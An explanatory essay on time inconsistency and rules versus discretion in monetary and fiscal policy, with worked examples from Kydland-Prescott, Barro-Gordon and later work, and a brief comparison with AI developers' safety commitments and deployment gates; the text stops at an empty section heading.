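# Time inconsistency and the choice between rules and discretion, in monetary policy and in AI deployment

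## Central banks, expectations and promises about the future

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best choice in advance but no longer the best when the time comes to act, even though the planner's aims and information have not changed. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and have applied it mainly to monetary policy. A central bank gains from promising low inflation, but once people have believed the promise and signed contracts based on it, the bank may gain more by breaking it. Many governments have responded by giving their central banks policy rules, inflation targets and independence from ministers. Companies that build advanced AI now make promises of a similar form about the conditions a model must meet before they release it more widely or let it act with less supervision, and they too must later decide whether to keep those promises.

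### Interest rates, spending and prices

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money, mainly by setting a very short-term interest rate. In Britain this is Bank Rate, the interest that the Bank of England pays on money that commercial banks leave with it overnight. Burr and Willems (2024), in *About a rate of (general) interest*, explain how this rate affects the wider economy. No bank has a reason to lend to another for less than it can earn at the Bank of England, so Bank Rate sets a minimum for the interest on overnight loans. Rates on longer loans depend largely on where lenders think Bank Rate will go. Between December 2021 and June 2022 the Bank of England raised Bank Rate by just under one percentage point, yet longer-term rates rose by nearly 1.7 points, partly because investors saw inflation building and expected further increases.

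Higher interest rates hold back spending in several ways. Households with mortgages pay more each month, and survey evidence cited by Burr and Willems suggests that British borrowers cut their spending by about £50 for every extra £100 of mortgage payments, while savers are less likely to spend the extra interest they receive. Firms put off buying machines because credit costs more. The pound tends to rise, which makes imports cheaper. When customers spend less, firms find it harder to raise prices and workers find it harder to win large pay rises, so inflation slows. This can take up to two years, according to the Bank of England's *How do higher interest rates help to lower inflation?* The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the British studies that Burr and Willems collect, an unexpected rise of one percentage point in Bank Rate lowers prices by 0.3% to 1.0% when the effect is at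 its peak, and output by 0.5% to 1.4%. A cut in rates raises output and jobs for a time, and also raises prices.

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. At 2% inflation, a basket of goods that costs £100 this year costs £102 next year. The British government has instructed the Bank of England to meet a publicly announced inflation target of 2%. According to the Bank of England's *What is inflation?*, inflation averaged 2% between 1997 and 2021. It then rose to a peak of 11.1% in October 2022.

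Natural output is the amount an economy produces when nobody has misjudged inflation and nothing is pushing inflation up or down. Central banks usually call it potential output, which the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2024) defines as the most an economy can produce while keeping inflation low and stable. Output can exceed this level for a while, because staff can work overtime and factories can run extra shifts, but wages and costs then rise.

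The natural level of output is not an ideal either. The American economist Milton Friedman introduced the matching term for jobs, the "natural rate of unemployment". In his Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment* (1976), he stressed that the rate is not a fixed number and that it depends on things such as how well the labour market works and how much competition there is. A government may reasonably wish that natural output were higher, but interest rates cannot make it so for long because of what people expect.

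### The forecast inside every contract

Anyone who agrees to a future payment has to guess what the money will buy. The rate at which people expect prices to rise is called expected inflation. Brookings' *What are inflation expectations?* explains that if everyone expects prices to rise by 3% over the next year, firms will want to raise their own prices by at least 3%, and workers will ask for similar raises.

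The real value of a pay agreement depends on later inflation. In April 2025, unions and employers in Swedish industry agreed on raises of 6.4% over two years (Sveriges Ingenjörer, *New Industry Agreements Finalized*, 2025). If Swedish prices rise by 2% a year, workers end the deal with about 2.3% more purchasing power. If prices rise by 4% a year, workers end it with about 1.6% less, and in real terms their employers pay them less than either side expected.

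Loans work the same way. A lender who expects 2% inflation and wants to earn 2% in purchasing power will ask for roughly 4% interest. Economists call the 4% the nominal rate and the 2% gain in purchasing power the real rate. If inflation turns out higher than the lender expected, the borrower gains at the lender's expense.

These guesses matter because people cannot revise every price and wage each day. Burr and Willems report that before the pandemic only about a fifth of British prices changed in any given month, and that British wages typically change once a year. Contracts are costly to write, and customers dislike frequent price changes. So a forecast made in January still affects prices and wages in the autumn, whatever has happened since. This delay also allows a central bank to influence output. If all prices and wages adjusted at once, extra spending would raise prices without leading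 firms to produce more.

How far expectations drive inflation, rather than follow it, is less settled than central bankers' speeches might suggest. The conventional estimate, given by Brookings, is that one extra percentage point of expected inflation adds about one point to actual inflation, other things equal. Davidson (2026), in *Inflation Expectations Matter a Lot. But Why?*, reports both support and doubts from economists at the US Federal Reserve. One study found that Americans who expected inflation to keep rising after the pandemic were more likely to look for a better-paid job, which is one way expectations can raise wages. But in the 1970s expectations sometimes rose only after inflation had risen, and Patrick Higgins of the Atlanta Fed told Davidson that it is hard to say which caused which. The theory of time inconsistency can hold despite much of this doubt. It requires that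 people put some forecast of inflation into their contracts, and that the forecast depend partly on what they think the central bank will do.

### Why only a surprise raises output

In 1958 the New Zealand economist A. W. Phillips published a curve fitted to British data for 1861 to 1913. Wages had risen fast when unemployment was low and slowly when it was high, and the figures for 1948 to 1957 lay close to the same line. *From Trade-offs to Policy Ineffectiveness* (Humphrey, 1986) recounts how economists then restated the relation in terms of prices, and how many took it to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting steady inflation. When policymakers tried this in the 1960s and 1970s, the relation broke down, and unemployment was high at inflation rates that had once accompanied low unemployment.

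Friedman and another American economist, Edmund Phelps, had predicted the failure on theoretical grounds. In Friedman's account, when spending rises unexpectedly, a producer cannot tell whether demand has risen just for his goods or for goods in general. He assumes the rise is at least partly specific to him, so he raises output and offers higher wages to attract staff. Employment rises because those wages seem low to him relative to the price of his own product, which has gone up, but high to workers, who judge wages by prices in general and have not yet noticed that these are rising too.

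Workers then see that the cost of living has risen, employers see that their other costs have risen too, and employment drifts back to where it started. It may dip below that level while people are stuck with contracts they signed on a wrong forecast. The higher inflation remains. Friedman summarized the principle as "Only surprises matter". In his extreme case, everyone foresees 20% inflation and writes it into every contract, and unemployment is the same as it would be with stable prices.

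Economists call the repaired relation the expectations-augmented Phillips curve. In terms of output it fits on one line:

y = yₙ + b(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, yₙ is natural output, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they set wages and prices. The number b is positive and measures how strongly output responds to a surprise. If b is 1 and people expected 2% inflation but get 4%, output is 2% above its natural level. If they expected 4% and get 4%, the bracket is zero and output is at its natural level. The same is true if they expected 20% and get 20%, because only the forecasting error moves output away from its natural level.

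If people simply expect next year's inflation to match this year's, a central bank can keep them underestimating inflation only by raising it again and again, from 2% to 4%, then to 6%, then to 8%. Friedman concluded that unemployment stays below its natural rate only while inflation accelerates. If people also think about what the central bank has reason to do next, even repeated increases may fail to surprise them.

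Humphrey traces this idea, which is much older than its mathematical form, to John Stuart Mill. In the early nineteenth century, Mill argued against the pamphleteer Thomas Attwood that an unexpected rise in prices may stimulate trade by creating a false impression of demand, but that a slump follows when the impression fades.

### A promise, and the same bank two years later

When a central bank announces that it will hold inflation at 2% and people believe it, workers settle for modest raises, lenders ask for modest interest, and a jump in the price of oil does not set off a round of wage claims. Central bankers say that expectations are "anchored" when a burst of inflation hardly moves them. Davidson reports that economists at the Federal Reserve give anchored expectations part of the credit for American inflation falling from over 7% in mid-2022 to 2.3% in September 2024 without undue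 harm to jobs, which is rare.

Two years later, people have believed the bank's promise, and unions have just signed pay deals with 3% raises, which would leave their members 1% better off at 2% inflation. The bank's officials have the same goals as before and have learned nothing new about the economy. The only change is that wages are now fixed by contract. If the bank keeps its promise, inflation is 2% and output is at its natural level. If it cuts interest rates and lets inflation reach 4%, workers are 1% worse off, employers hire more because labour is cheaper than they had planned for, and, with b at 1, output is 2% above natural. Officials who care about jobs and think natural output is too low could prefer the second outcome. This option did not exist when they made the promise, because no wages had yet been fixed that surprise inflation could erode.

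Real central banks cannot time surprise inflation so precisely. A change in interest rates takes up to two years to have its full effect, and by then many workers have renegotiated their wages. This delay weakens the temptation to create surprise inflation, but does not remove it as long as some wage contracts outlast the delay.

What the bank does at this point depends on whether it has discretion or follows a policy rule. Under discretion, it chooses whatever looks best at each date, so the promise of two years ago is one consideration among others. A policy rule sets out in advance what the bank will do in each circumstance, and the bank follows it. Buol and Vaughan (2003) point out in *Rules vs. Discretion* that a rule can prescribe different responses to different events, provided that it specifies them beforehand.

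Discretion can lead to worse outcomes than a rule, even though a bank that is free to choose can always do what the rule would have prescribed, because unions can anticipate the bank's choice. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer on an economics blog, states that people who see that the bank will be tempted have little reason to believe its promise, so they set higher wages and prices from the start. This is the core of the argument that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1977, and economists have since calculated how much worse outcomes are under discretion.

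In practice, central banks combine rules and discretion. In November 2026 the Bank of England committee that sets Bank Rate voted 8–1 to raise it to 4%. British inflation had reached 3.5% in September, mainly because of energy prices, and the committee expected it to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) keeps to the 2% target but describes policy as "not on a pre-set path", which means the committee has a fixed aim and decides at each meeting how to pursue it. A central bank can miss its target because energy prices have jumped and still be keeping its promise. But outsiders see mostly the inflation figure, so they may struggle to tell whether the bank is still committed to the target.

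### Promises about AI models

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Several of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. A framework might require the company to put strong protections against misuse and theft in place before proceeding with a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company makes this commitment before it has such a model, much as a central bank announces its target before anyone signs wage contracts.

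The framework is tested when the company faces an expansion decision, which is a choice to give a model more users, more autonomy, more access or a riskier use. For example, a model that used to suggest changes to a company's software might be allowed to make them without a person's approval. A gate is a test or condition that must be met before the expansion goes ahead. The driving test is one example. Learners may not drive alone until an examiner, rather than the learner, decides that they have passed. The standard is set before they book the test, and it is not lowered for someone who has a new job starting on Monday. A developer that writes its own gate, judges its own results and can revise the gate on the day of the decision has kept most of its discretion, even if the document reads like a rule.

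It is unclear whether developers face the same temptation as central banks to break their promises, since a company may have good reasons to change its mind about a model that it has only just learned to test. A central bank also has good reasons to change course when war drives up the price of energy. Any commitment firm enough to prevent a bank or developer from giving in to temptation will sometimes prevent it from making a sensible change too. Both therefore have to judge when a commitment is worth the loss of freedom to decide later.

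## What time inconsistency is, and what it is not

In the 1970s many economists proposed planning policy with optimal control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to steer machines. At each moment the engineer takes the best action given the machine's current state, and assumes that later actions will be chosen the same way. This works for a rocket, whose path depends on the thrust it has had so far. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that it fails for an economy, because people decide what to do today partly by forecasting what the government will do tomorrow. They described government planning as "a game against rational economic agents" rather than a game against nature.

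### The effect that drops out

Two periods are enough to show the problem. Let p₁ and p₂ stand for the government's policy in each period, and x₁ and x₂ for what the public does. Everybody agrees on how good each outcome is, and S measures it. The government has no private aims and simply wants S to be as high as possible. Because people look ahead, what they do in the first period depends on policy in both periods:

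x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂)

What they do in the second period depends on policy and on what they did before:

x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂)

If the government settles p₂ at the start, a small change in p₂ affects S in three ways. It has a direct effect, it changes what people do in the second period, and it changes what they do in the first, because they know the policy before they act. At the best p₂ these effects add up to zero, since otherwise the government could do better by moving p₂ a little:

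∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) + (∂X₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

Each fraction measures how much the quantity on top changes when the quantity below it rises slightly.

Now suppose that the government waits and chooses p₂ in the second period. By then x₁ is already fixed, so the long last term disappears and the government picks the p₂ at which the remaining terms add up to zero. In general, that is a different policy. It is the same only if people's first-period behaviour did not depend on p₂ or did not affect S.

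People foresee this, as the unions did with the central bank, so the government never gets the benefit of the plan it announced. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in their model is not short-sighted, since it weighs every future effect of its decision. It leaves out only the effect that expectations of the decision had on earlier behaviour, which a later policymaker has no reason to count.

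Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at each date given what has already happened. The term can confuse newcomers because discretion produces consistent policy in this sense, and that policy is usually worse than following a rule.

### Floods and patents

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain where nobody should live. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of families would gain £50 million from building houses there. Floods would do £100 million of damage to the houses, and levees to prevent it would cost taxpayers £80 million. Once the houses are built, the government builds the levees, because spending £80 million saves £100 million. The families gain £50 million and taxpayers pay £80 million, so the country is £30 million worse off than if nobody had built there.

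If the government could bind itself never to build levees, the families would compare a gain of £50 million with damage of £100 million and stay away. The government would never have to stand by during a flood, because no one would be living there. An announcement alone is not enough, since the families can work out what the government will do when the water rises. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the plain would also solve the problem, because it controls the families' decision directly, whatever they forecast about the government's response.

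A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which keeps the price high. Once the invention exists, the government is tempted to cancel the patent, because the public would gain if anyone could copy the invention. But inventors who expected this would invent less. Kydland and Prescott remark that hardly anyone recommends cancelling patents, even though that looks best after the event. Economists instead ask how long patents should last, and they take into account the effect on future inventors. Kydland and Prescott complained that the same economists forgot this reasoning when they advised on inflation and unemployment.

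A dispute at the time over oil companies' profits was less clear-cut. Supporters of taxing away the "excessive" profits argued that this could not affect investments already made. Kydland and Prescott accepted this point, but suspected that companies were already holding back from investing in new sources of oil because they expected such measures.

### Taxes on savings and on money

Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, applied the argument to taxes on capital, meaning savings that people have invested. UC Davis' *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, a set of lecture slides, covers three versions of the model. In one, used as a benchmark, the government can collect a fixed sum from everybody whatever they do. In the other two, it can tax only capital and labour, and it has the power to commit in one but not the other. Students solve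 the version without commitment by working backwards. They find the taxes the government will choose once people have saved, then work out how much people will save if they expect those taxes.

A government that sets both taxes in advance should follow a rule named after the economist Frank Ramsey. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains why the two won the Nobel prize, states it as

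[θ/(1 − θ)] × e_K = [τ/(1 − τ)] × e_L

where θ is the tax rate on capital, τ is the tax rate on labour, and e_K and e_L measure how strongly the supply of each responds to what its owner keeps after tax. The less responsive one bears the higher tax, because taxing it drives away less activity. Before people save, e_K is well above zero. After they have saved it is zero, because the capital is already there, and the same formula now tells the government to take what it can from capital before it taxes any wages.

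Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, gives a numerical example. Households own 3 units of goods. They can invest them and earn 20%, or hide them and earn nothing but avoid tax. The government needs 2 units of revenue in half of all periods and none in the other half. If everyone has invested, a government that looks only at the current period takes all 2 units from capital, since this discourages nobody from working. The tax on capital is then 67% half the time, or 33% on average, on an investment that returns 20%. Households that expect this hide their goods. The government must then raise all its revenue from wages, which it taxes at 40% whenever it needs money. A rule that capped the capital tax at 40% would lower its average to 20%, just low enough for households to invest, and the wage tax would be only about 11% in the periods when the government needs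 revenue.

Models fitted to real economies give less dramatic results. In *Time-consistent optimal fiscal policy over the business cycle*, Feng (2015) estimates that the loss when a government cannot commit is about 0.22% of American consumption. This estimate assumes the best outcome available when people can respond to the government's past conduct. The loss may be larger if they cannot.

Calvo (1978), in *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Policy in a Monetary Economy*, found that time inconsistency also arises when governments use inflation to raise revenue. Inflation works like a tax on cash, since the notes people hold lose value while the government gains by printing new ones. People who expect high inflation hold less cash, which is inconvenient for them. But once they are holding cash, the government can raise revenue through a burst of inflation before they can react. Calvo proved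 that if people have perfect foresight and every available tax distorts behaviour, the best monetary policy is time-inconsistent. Because this argument does not involve unemployment, even a central bank that did not care about jobs could be tempted to create inflation if its government needed money.

Yang (2024) has since rewritten Calvo's model so that the planner can compute the best plan one step at a time. At each step, the planner must treat the inflation rate promised at the previous step as binding. A government that starts afresh each period leaves that promise out of its calculation.

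### Why good intentions do not help

Stokey names two conditions that together create the problem: people's current choices must depend on what they expect the government to do later, and those choices must affect others. The flood-plain families impose a cost on taxpayers, and a household that invests creates capital that the government can tax instead of everyone's wages. The policymaker must also be unable to commit to its future policy, and the public must act first and be unable to reverse its choices. If savers could withdraw their capital when the tax was announced, the government would no longer be tempted to tax it heavily.

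Time inconsistency does not require a selfish government. In Stokey's account, all households are identical and the government wants only to make them as well off as possible, yet the outcome is plainly worse than one that seems achievable. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, make the same point about taxes, where the problem arises even if the government's only aim is the welfare of a representative individual.

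People with identical interests can need protection even from a government that shares those interests. Stokey explains that the households' interests are symmetrical rather than shared, since each household wants the others to invest and provide a tax base while its own goods stay hidden. If the government could fool them all into investing and then tax the capital, they would all be better off that year, so a kind government has a motive to mislead them. But no household will volunteer to be fooled, and they all end up worse off when they all see through the government's announcement.

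### Problems that resemble it

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs. Writers on commitment often use him as a symbol, but his problem differs from a central bank's because the song changes what he wants.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, brought this kind of conflict into economic theory. Someone might prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but after 30 days take the £100 at once rather than wait another day for £110. Economists call this present bias. Shefrin (2025) gives the example of people who put a task off until tomorrow and, when tomorrow comes, put it off again. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the inconsistency in Strotz's theory comes from preferences that change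 over time, whereas in Kydland and Prescott's it comes from the constraints.

One way to distinguish time inconsistency from giving too much weight to the present is to ask whether the problem would remain if nobody were trying to predict the decision-maker. A castaway alone on an island may still eat next week's food tonight. A government that nobody was trying to predict would have no reason to regret its earlier plans, since nobody's behaviour would have depended on them. The two problems can occur together, as when a finance minister three months before an election gives too much weight to the present and also faces a public that has already saved.

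Changing a plan because of new evidence is not time inconsistency either. If the government learns that levees will cost £8 million rather than £80 million, houses on the flood plain become worthwhile and its old promise becomes a mistake. A useful test is whether the government would have written the exception into its original plan if it had thought of it, as it would have for cheap levees.

The test also helps when news and temptation arrive together. Suppose a company holds the patent on a drug, and an epidemic makes the drug far more valuable. The epidemic is news, and suspending the patent would save lives. But the prospect of large sales in an epidemic may have been one of the company's reasons for developing the drug. If the government would have refused to write an exception for epidemics into patent law, for fear that the drug would never be developed, then suspending the patent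 now is time-inconsistent, even though circumstances have changed. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the government would have refused, and the government itself may too.

Broken promises often follow elections. When new ministers reverse a policy because they want different things from their predecessors, the two groups disagree, but neither has been inconsistent. Time inconsistency would remain even if the same minister held office forever or each successor had identical aims. Stokey shows how turnover can make the problem worse. In her tax model, a short-sighted government may hold power in any period. Households therefore distrust all governments, and a far-sighted one has to tax capital less, or even subsidize it, to keep them investing. With the numbers given earlier, a simple cap on the capital tax gives better results than discretion once the chance of a short-sighted government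 exceeds 40%.

Stokey suspects that incompetence and pressure from interest groups explain many of the biggest policy errors better than time inconsistency does. A rule can guard against all three, so its success does not by itself show that time inconsistency was the problem.

Time inconsistency is also different from bad faith, which means making a promise one never intends to keep. A government may sincerely intend to refuse levees and change its mind only once the houses are built. Kydland and Prescott say their case against discretion does not rest on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Fischer's title describes a government that dissembles, but for its citizens' benefit. Sincerity makes little difference to the outcome in these models, because people judge what the government will have reason to do, not how sincere it sounds. Nor does time inconsistency require several parties, as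 a collective action problem does, where each would show restraint if the others did. A single government with no rivals can be time-inconsistent.

### If people do not look ahead

Kydland and Prescott concede that control theory would be the right tool if people formed their expectations mechanically from past prices. In *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, Tesfatsion (1986) proves a related result for a large class of models. In these models, the government's original plan remains the best one as time passes if people's decisions depend only on present conditions and how fast these are changing.

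How far people look ahead is therefore an empirical question, and Kydland and Prescott had little evidence on it. They argued that a change of government alters expectations at once, which would not happen if people forecast mechanically, and that the public knows about as much about the economy as policymakers do. They admitted that economists still disputed whether forecasts were rational. A survey study by Hirsch and Lovell had found that forecasting errors varied systematically with past sales. Kydland and Prescott replied that the survey might have measured expectations badly, and that people would stop making such errors once the study had revealed them. The second reply is weak, because few people read econometric studies.

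However, their argument requires only that people can partly predict policy, not that they have perfect foresight. A family choosing a plot on the flood plain can guess that the government will build levees there if it has seen levees go up around the last town that flooded.

McCallum (2004), in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, rejects the view that a government that cannot bind itself must end up with the worse policy. McCallum argues that if the government acts as though it were following a rule, people will in time learn from experience to expect this, and that those who think otherwise assume the public judges a new policy correctly from its first day. Lars Svensson, in a comment published with Stokey's review, objects to an earlier version of this advice. As far as Svensson knows, no one has built a model in which a policymaker who can see the gain from breaking the rule would choose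 to keep following it. Both may be right. The public would learn to trust a government that followed the rule for long enough, but the theory gives little reason to expect a government to do so.

### If promises can have conditions

Kydland and Prescott say in a footnote that uncertainty is not the central issue, because a rule can set different responses to different events. Conditions in a rule deal with foreseeable news, but they don't remove the temptation to break the rule. A government that promises to build no levees unless they cost less than £50 million will still want to build them for £80 million once the houses have been built.

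Nobody can list every circumstance, though. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, point out that the best plan depends on the model of the economy that the government believes when it commits itself, and that economists will later improve that model in ways they cannot foresee. If the government then recalculates everything, it has arguably broken its commitment, and if it does not, it follows a plan that it knows to be wrong. Brendon and Ellison see "no easy intermediate position" between the two. They also repeat Svensson's question of why the first day's point of view should govern all the later ones. They propose giving up the search for the best plan and choosing among policies that remain reasonably good from the standpoint of every date.

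### If a surprise gains nothing

A policymaker with nothing to gain from a surprise can easily keep its promises. Fischer's problem disappears if the government can raise all its revenue from taxes that do not discourage work or saving, because it can then achieve the ideal outcome without unexpectedly taking anyone's capital. Tesfatsion shows that, in general, such taxes are neither necessary nor sufficient for time consistency.

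*Time Consistency of Fiscal and Monetary Policy* (Persson, Persson and Svensson, 2006) describes a way to remove the gain from surprise inflation. Inflation reduces the real value of ordinary government debt, but not of debt whose payments rise with prices. In the paper's model, each government can leave its successor a mix of the two, with amounts and due dates chosen so that the benefit of a little surprise inflation exactly equals its cost. The successor then has no reason to depart from the plan, even though no law requires it to follow the plan.

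A central bank might remove the temptation to inflate by no longer trying to push output above the natural level. In his comment on Stokey's review, Svensson argues that many central banks had done this by 2002. He thinks this is the best single explanation for the apparent disappearance of inflation bias, the extra inflation that discretion produces without a lasting gain in output or jobs.

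## Why discretion produces too much inflation

Kydland and Prescott's 1977 article included a short example about inflation and unemployment. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983), Barro and Gordon added an account of how people form their expectations, which let them work out how much inflation a central bank with discretion will produce. A version with round numbers shows the whole argument.

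### Three outcomes

Let p be inflation and e the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and prices, both in per cent. Let y be output, measured here as the percentage by which it exceeds its natural level. If each point of surprise inflation adds one point of output, then

y = p − e

The policymaker dislikes inflation and would like output to be 4% above natural. A single number, the loss, measures how far the economy is from these two aims:

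loss = p² + (y − 4)²

A lower loss is better. Because the misses are squared, missing an aim by 2 points counts four times as much as missing it by 1. The ideal inflation rate is zero only to keep the arithmetic simple. With a 2% target, p and e would be actual and expected inflation minus 2 percentage points.

Suppose the central bank promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the bank keeps its promise. Then p and e are both zero and output is at its natural level. The loss is 0² + (0 − 4)² = 16, all of it because output is below the level the policymaker wants.

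Once contracts are signed, however, e is fixed and the bank can gain from a surprise. Raising inflation from 0% to 1% adds 1 to the loss through higher prices but subtracts 7 through higher output, because (0 − 4)² is 16 and (1 − 4)² is 9. Going from 1% to 2% adds 3 and subtracts 5. Going from 2% to 3% would add 5 and subtract only 3, so the bank stops at 2%. Output is then 2% above natural and the loss is 2² + (2 − 4)² = 8, half the loss if the bank had kept its promise.

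People who understand the bank's aims will not go on expecting zero. The same weighing of costs and gains gives the bank's best choice for any level of expected inflation:

p = (e + 4)/2

If people expect 2% inflation, the bank chooses 3%, and if they expect 3%, it chooses 3.5%. Only when they expect 4% does the bank choose the rate they expect. Raising or lowering inflation by one point from there would add 9 to the loss and take off 7. Because everybody foresaw the 4% inflation, output is no higher than if the bank had kept its promise, and the loss is 4² + (0 − 4)² = 32.

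| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above natural | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept promise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| Surprise | 0% | 2% | 2% | 8 |
| Foreseen discretion | 4% | 4% | 0% | 32 |

The 4% inflation in the last row is the inflation bias. The bank cannot escape it by refusing to inflate. If people expect 4% and the bank delivers zero, employers have to pay wages that assumed 4% inflation, output falls to 4% below its natural level, and the loss is 64. Given what people expect, the bank is already making its best choice. Barro and Gordon compare telling it to keep prices stable with telling firms to produce more from the same inputs.

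*Rules versus Discretion* (Barro, 1984) ranks three outcomes. The ideal would be zero inflation with output 4% above natural, which would bring the loss to zero. An enforced rule is second best, and discretion is third. The policymaker's attempt to get closer to the ideal through surprise inflation moves the economy from second best to third.

### What makes the bias larger

The numbers in the example can vary. Let w be the weight that the policymaker gives to output relative to inflation, b the output gained from each point of surprise inflation, and g the number of points by which the policymaker wants output to exceed its natural level. Inflation under discretion is then

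p = w × b × g

In the example, w and b are 1 and g is 4. A policymaker who cares twice as much about output produces inflation of 8% and gains no extra output. Barro and Gordon point out that a policymaker who accepts many economists' argument that inflation does little harm gives inflation less weight and ends up with more of it.

In Barro and Gordon's account, a well-meaning policymaker wants more output than the economy naturally produces because taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work. Someone deciding whether to work extra hours considers the pay after tax, but the rest of the country also gains from the tax. People therefore work less than would be best for everyone. If nothing distorted their choices, both g and the bias would be zero.

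Barro and Gordon wrote their own version in terms of unemployment, and assumed that the policymaker aims for a fixed fraction of the natural rate. If the fraction is 80%, the policymaker wants unemployment to be 1 point below the natural rate when that rate is 5%, and 1.5 points below when it is 7.5%. The rise in the natural rate therefore increases the inflation bias by half, even though the policymaker's attitudes have not changed. This gave them a possible explanation for rising inflation in the United States, where the natural rate had gone up. They admitted that it was hard to justify assuming that the gap widens as the natural rate rises.

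They also predicted that inflation would rise when a country left the gold standard, because its policymakers would lose a commitment that had restrained them. The model leaves out any effect of today's inflation on the bank's reputation, and concern for that reputation could restrain the bank without a formal rule.

### Do central bankers aim too high?

The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, thinks central bankers do not behave like the one in the model. While in office, Blinder (1994) told the *Wall Street Journal* that the goal was to get unemployment to around its natural rate and not to overshoot. He said policy would sometimes be too tight or too loose by accident, but inflation would not creep upwards. He later argued that officials who know they cannot hold unemployment below its natural rate will not try to.

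If Blinder is right, the 4 in the loss becomes a zero. The bank then does best by setting inflation at half the rate people expect. The only expectation that turns out to be correct is zero, so discretion does no harm. Blinder (2006), in *Monetary Policy Today*, considered the debate over inflation bias finished, though he allowed that others might disagree.

The same paper gives some reasons to disagree. Blinder notes that weak competition may keep output too low, which is another reason to want output above its natural level. He also asks why a central bank should object to low unemployment if inflation stays down, as it did in the United States when unemployment fell to 3.9% at the end of the 1990s. But Alex Cukierman has shown that a bank that doesn't object to low unemployment can bring back the inflation bias. Suppose the bank minds only when output falls below its natural level, and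 events after it has acted are equally likely to push output up or down by 4 points. The bank will then allow some extra inflation to guard against a slump. People foresee this and, with the other numbers unchanged, inflation settles at 2%, although the bank never wanted output above its natural level.

Elected politicians may also want more output than central bankers do. Chappell and McGregor (2003), in *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?*, read the records of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, from 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns chaired the Federal Reserve. They found no case of the committee following an outsider's instructions, but its members often worried about what politicians would tolerate. In February 1974, committee member Jeffrey Bucher doubted that Congress would accept unemployment of 5% and was sure that it would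 not accept 6%. In January 1977, Burns, who hoped that Jimmy Carter would reappoint him, warned that slower money growth would look like an attempt to frustrate the incoming president. A central banker who privately accepts the natural rate may still act like the policymaker in the model if politicians who can punish him do not accept it.

Besides reducing unemployment, surprise inflation works like a tax and reduces the real value of public debt, which gives governments another motive to create it. Barro and Gordon therefore predict higher inflation in countries with larger debts, and in wartime. Blinder's objection does not address this motive.

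### A cost that remains without the temptation

Clarida, Galí and Gertler (1999), in *The Science of Monetary Policy*, show that a central bank can gain from commitment even if it is content with natural output. They use a New Keynesian model, in which firms know that they may be unable to change their prices for some time. A firm that expects costs to rise next year therefore charges more now. In simplified notation, inflation in any period is

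p = λx + βp′ + u

Here x is the output gap, the amount by which output exceeds its natural level, and λ measures how strongly the gap affects prices. p′ is the inflation that firms expect in the next period, and β is a number close to 1. The last term, u, is a cost shock, meaning anything that raises firms' costs other than strong demand. Today's inflation now depends on what people expect inflation to be tomorrow, whereas in this section's first model, output depended on what they had expected inflation to be today.

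Without cost shocks, the bank can keep both inflation and output where it wants them. Woodford's *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy* (2010) explains that these shocks force the bank to choose between the two aims, and that the best choice under commitment then differs from the choice under discretion.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows the difference. Let λ and β be 1, and suppose that a cost shock of 5 hits in the first year only. The bank wants inflation and the output gap to be zero, and its loss is the sum of their squares over both years. Under discretion, once the shock is gone in the second year, the bank has no reason to hold output down. Inflation and the output gap are therefore zero that year, and firms expect this. In the first year, the bank splits the effect of the shock evenly between inflation and output, so inflation is 2.5%, output is 2.5% below its natural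 level, and the loss is 12.5.

Now suppose the bank can bind itself to keep output 1% below natural in the second year, so that prices fall by 1%. Firms that expect falling prices raise their own by less in the first year. Inflation is then only 2% and output is 2% below natural, which gives a loss of 8. The second year adds 2, for a total of 10. When the second year comes, however, the bank would prefer to cancel the promised slump, because the shock is over and the slump brings no benefit. If firms expect it to cancel, the total loss goes back to 12.5.

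Economists call this extra loss from discretion stabilization bias. It makes the economy's response to each cost shock worse than it could be, but it need not raise inflation on average, because cost shocks can push inflation up or down.

Estimates of the harm from a lack of commitment vary widely. Dennis and Söderström measured it as the permanent rise in inflation that would do equal harm, and got between 0.05 and 3.6 percentage points, depending on the model and on how much the central bank cared about output. The midpoint was 0.15 points in some models and between 1 and 1.5 in others. Paez-Farrell (2023), in *On the unimportance of commitment for monetary policy*, finds that the gain from commitment is zero or negligible if the conflict between inflation and output comes from shocks that affect some industries more than others.

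Clarida and colleagues observed in 1999 that no major central bank had made a binding commitment about its future policy, and suggested that too little may be known about the economy to write a binding rule. Clerc and Boianovsky (2026) report that central banks still have not endorsed an explicit commitment to a rule that takes past events into account, more than two decades after Woodford first proposed one. Such a rule would sometimes require a central bank to hold back output after the original problem had passed, which would be hard to explain to people who lost their jobs as a result.

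### Did time inconsistency cause the inflation of the 1970s?

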